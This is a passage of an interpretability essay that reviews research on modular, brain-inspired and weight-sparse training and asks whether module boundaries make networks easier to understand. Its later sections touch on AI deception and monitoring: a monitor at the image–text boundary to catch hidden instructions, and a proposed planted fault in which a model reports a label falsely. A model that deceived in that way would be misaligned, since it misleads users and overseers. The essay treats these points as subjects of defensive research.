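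To make a network modular, Golechha and colleagues reward clusterability during training:

L = L_CE − λC

L_CE is the usual prediction loss, and λ sets how much weight the separation gets. Filan and colleagues had already trained fully connected networks to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues first tried starting from the network's own clusters, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they divided the neurons into equal blocks. Training therefore determines only what each module does, not where its boundaries are.

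The CIFAR-10 network had four modules, and their jobs were partly recognisable. One module could identify deer with the other three switched off, and the network could no longer identify deer reliably without it. Another module did the same for trucks.

For each class, the researchers also removed every unnecessary connection and counted the remaining parameters. The circuits for the ten classes had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the reported differences ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%. The CIFAR-10 circuits were already small, at under 1% of the network's parameters.

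It is less clear how much accuracy a network loses by being made modular. Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss of performance and an accuracy above 95% on every CIFAR-10 class in the modular network, but they do not give matching figures for the ordinary one. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly with completely separate modules. For GPT-2 small, the researchers increased the separation in each layer only until performance began to suffer, so the small loss there is partly a result of the procedure.

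The GPT-2 results also cast doubt on whether the modules specialise. The researchers divided feed-forward layers into four modules and left one on at a time. In an ordinary model trained further on the same text, about 30% of previously correct predictions failed whichever module was left on, compared with about 1% in the modular model. But according to the paper's appendix, three of the four modules were each sufficient alone for many of the modular model's predictions. If modules can replace one another, they are not specialists, and describing one would not help a researcher understand what the others do differently.

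### Brain-inspired modular training

One commenter on Ngo's essay objected that artificial networks have no cost for long connections, which might be what makes brains modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, add such a cost. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection in proportion to its length:

L = L_task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

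Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection. A connection of strength 1 over a distance of 2 gets the same penalty as one of strength 2 over a distance of 1. A similar but smaller penalty applies to the neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs.

Training could get stuck with two closely related neurons at opposite ends of a layer, so every 200 steps the method checks whether swapping the positions of two neurons would lower the total loss. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

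The resulting modules can be visible in a drawing of the network. When the task was to compute two formulas that depended on different inputs, the network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. In another task, only six hidden neurons remained in use, and the researchers could write out the whole network as an equation.

The method lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 98.0% and left it at 100% on three simpler tasks. On the four tasks that involved predicting a number, it multiplied the error by 1.3 to 11, though the error was small to begin with.

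Modules that are easy to see can still depend heavily on each other. A network trained on addition modulo 59 had three visible branches, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the branches vote on the answer. A researcher could study how each branch represents numbers, but would have to study all three together to explain the answers. Tiny random changes to the starting weights also changed the layout of the later layers, so a description of one network may not fit another trained the same way.

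These networks are very small. The transformer in *Seeing is Believing* has two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, and most of the experiments take minutes on a laptop. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons that learned 20 cognitive tasks. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together and strongly connected. A summary from the researchers' institute describes scaling to modern architectures as an open question.

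In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used a similar penalty for agents that move around a small grid. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Separate modules formed for movement along each axis, and the researchers confirmed what each module did by changing the weights. They also developed an algorithm that finds the modules automatically, which would be essential in a network too large to inspect by eye.

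In one game, an agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. Both of its movement modules needed the key's identity, so they kept using it however strong the penalty was. In the games with obstacles, strong penalties made the modules fully independent, but the networks also gave more priority to the goal and less to the obstacles, and success rates fell moderately. These networks may have become easier to understand partly because they were doing less.

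### What a smaller circuit measures

Researchers often use circuit size to measure how understandable a network is. A smaller circuit gives a person fewer parts to examine, but those parts aren't necessarily easier to find or understand.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether modular training speeds up an automatic search for circuits, in this case the neurons that a digit classifier used to detect circles.

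| Training method | Circuit sparsity | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.864 | 95.4 seconds |
| Penalty on all connections | 0.955 | 94.3 seconds |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 0.986 | 93.8 seconds |

The modular network's circuit had only about a tenth as many connections as the ordinary network's, but the search took just 1.7% less time because it tests every neuron in turn, regardless of the number of connections. Nainani describes the shorter search as a significant improvement in efficiency, but training with position exchanges needed about 1.5 times as much memory.

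The smaller circuit may not be evidence that circle detection became simpler. In the ordinary network, the circuits for straight lines and circles had exactly the same sparsity. This would happen if the search always kept the same number of neurons. The differences in the table would then only mean that some networks had fewer connections overall.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and then retrained it. The weights became more modular, as measured by the difference between the model's normalised cut and that of shuffled copies. This difference rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

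Zhang then found circuits for 100 classes of object. Each circuit was a small set of nodes (individual activations or parts of attention heads) that reproduced the model's own decisions about whether a picture belonged to the class. The circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the original model, but removing 70% or 90% of the weights at random would alone leave about 3.3 or 10 times fewer. The circuits had slightly more nodes than the original ones, which contained 15.0% of all nodes on average. Circuits for different classes also overlapped as much as they did in the original model. Zhang concludes that more modular weights are not evidence of simpler decisions.

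Golechha and colleagues also measured circuits by counting parameters, so their finding of smaller circuits has the same problem. A layer split into four separate modules of equal size has a quarter of its possible connections, so a circuit could have fewer parameters without involving fewer neurons. Counting the neurons in each circuit would show whether modular training had simplified the decision or only removed connections.

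Zhang's result applies to weights removed after training, and training a network with few connections from the start may have a different effect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

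Gao and colleagues call this count "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied circuits for three tasks by hand. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to end quoted text, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average and might cause the model to close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

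This is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error they had not seen. But it doesn't show how much work the sparse weights saved. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers don't report how long the same work would take in an ordinary model. They also chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

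An automated score has a similar limitation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained, far more than in dense models. But explaining single weights does not show how thousands of them together produce a decision. Soligo and colleagues cite a more demanding standard, how easily a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation.

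### Modules that nobody enforced

The gains from enforced modules may not carry over to emergent ones. Golechha and colleagues chose the module boundaries themselves, and training removed most of the connections that crossed them. Researchers studying an ordinary model have neither advantage. If Pythia-70m is divided into four modules without modular training, connections between modules account for about three-quarters of its squared connection strength, so studying one module by itself would leave out most of what affects it.

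Emergent modules can have separate functions even when their weights are entangled. Armstrong and colleagues found groups of neurons for different languages that barely overlapped, but the neurons were so scattered that every block of 128 neighbouring neurons contained at least one of them. A drawing of the network would not reveal such groups. Armstrong and colleagues could find them because they had already chosen which languages to compare, just as Han and colleagues had chosen their four domains. It would be much harder to find a module for a function that nobody has thought of.

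Gao and colleagues tried to carry the gain over to an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it and adding "bridges", small trained components that translate the activity of each model into that of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A second experiment, on code punctuation, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and both experiments used very simple tasks.

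Another option is to build the separation into the architecture. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a language model with 29 million parameters, this worsened performance by 8% when the parts were fully independent and by 2.5% when some mixing was allowed. Mixtures of experts already have separate parts, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers usually optimise the routers to balance loads, not to make the model easier to understand. These designs could make a network easier to understand, but that would not show that multimodal training does the same.

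### What a boundary between images and text leaves unexplained

Suppose the first 12 layers of a 48-layer model did all of its image processing and nothing else. This is a tidier version of the implicit encoder in Gemma 4 12B. A researcher studying how the model recognises letters in a photograph could skip the other 36 layers. The division would help less in a search for the cause of deception, because ruling out the first 12 layers would still leave three-quarters of the model to search.

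There is also little reason to expect a module for deception on either side of such a boundary. The same shared layers could produce a false answer about a photograph and a false answer about a written document. The same applies to planning, so such a boundary would not be enough for Ngo's module pruning. None of the experiments on trained models described here located deception. Gao and colleagues mention it only as a possible subject for future work with bridges.

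Knowing the boundary between the image stage and the shared layers could still help explain a particular false answer. Suppose a model is given a photograph of an invoice stamped "unpaid" and answers that the bill has been paid. A researcher could train a probe to read the stamp from the activity at that boundary. If the probe fails, the error may have arisen in the image stage. If it succeeds, the error probably arose later, and the researcher can focus on the shared layers.

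Even then, the model may have failed to use the information rather than deceived anyone. Pang and colleagues' model, for example, gave wrong counts of stones although a probe could recover the right ones. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to understand what happens in the shared layers, which the boundary does not explain.

### What coarse boundaries are good for

A defender of the claim could reply that module boundaries can be useful to researchers even without a complete explanation. A rough map can help them decide where to monitor a model, find where different kinds of information merge, and choose which lesions to try.

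Monitoring is the most plausible safety use of modules. If a model finishes processing a picture before combining its contents with the user's request, a monitor between those two steps could record what the model extracted from the picture. It might detect hidden written instructions before later layers use them. In Inkling-Small, the boundary tokens would be natural places to look for combined information, if the model depends on them.

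Knowing when image information comes to resemble text led to back-patching, which raised accuracy on images. Distinguishing image positions from text positions also allowed Ge and colleagues to scope their lesions.

The reply is persuasive for questions about perception and the flow of information. But multimodal input can provide much of this help even in a network without emergent modules. Researchers know which tokens came from a picture because they supplied the picture, so they can monitor those tokens, move their activations or limit a lesion to them. Text labels for visual features don't need modules either.

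### How to measure a saving in effort

None of these studies timed people as they tried to understand modular and ordinary networks with the same accuracy and similar training data. Such an experiment would also need a third network with as many zero weights as the modular one but no modules, because sparse connections alone might make a network easier to understand.

The experimenters could plant a fault in every model. One fault might be perceptual, such as misreading a certain kind of label. Another might make the model read a label correctly but report it falsely under a particular condition. Teams who did not know about the faults would then have the same tools and a fixed number of hours to explain the model's behaviour.

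For the modular models, some teams would receive the true map of the modules, some a random map with the same number of parts, and some no map. The random map is a control, because any division of a large model might help people organise their work. If the true map helped teams no more than a random one, any benefit would not come from the actual module boundaries.

The teams' explanations should be scored by how accurate their predictions are. Each team could predict the model's answers to new inputs, including some designed to trigger the fault, and the effects of untried lesions. A separate group that saw only the model's inputs and outputs would show how well people can make these predictions without looking inside. The final measure would be the hours a team needs to reach a given accuracy, reported with the extra resources needed to train the modular model.

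Comparing the two faults would test whether the boundaries between modules match the questions people ask. If a map of image and text processing helped researchers find the misreading faster but not the false report, it would be useful for studying perception but not deception. Researchers could then test whether a map organised by task does better on the same models.
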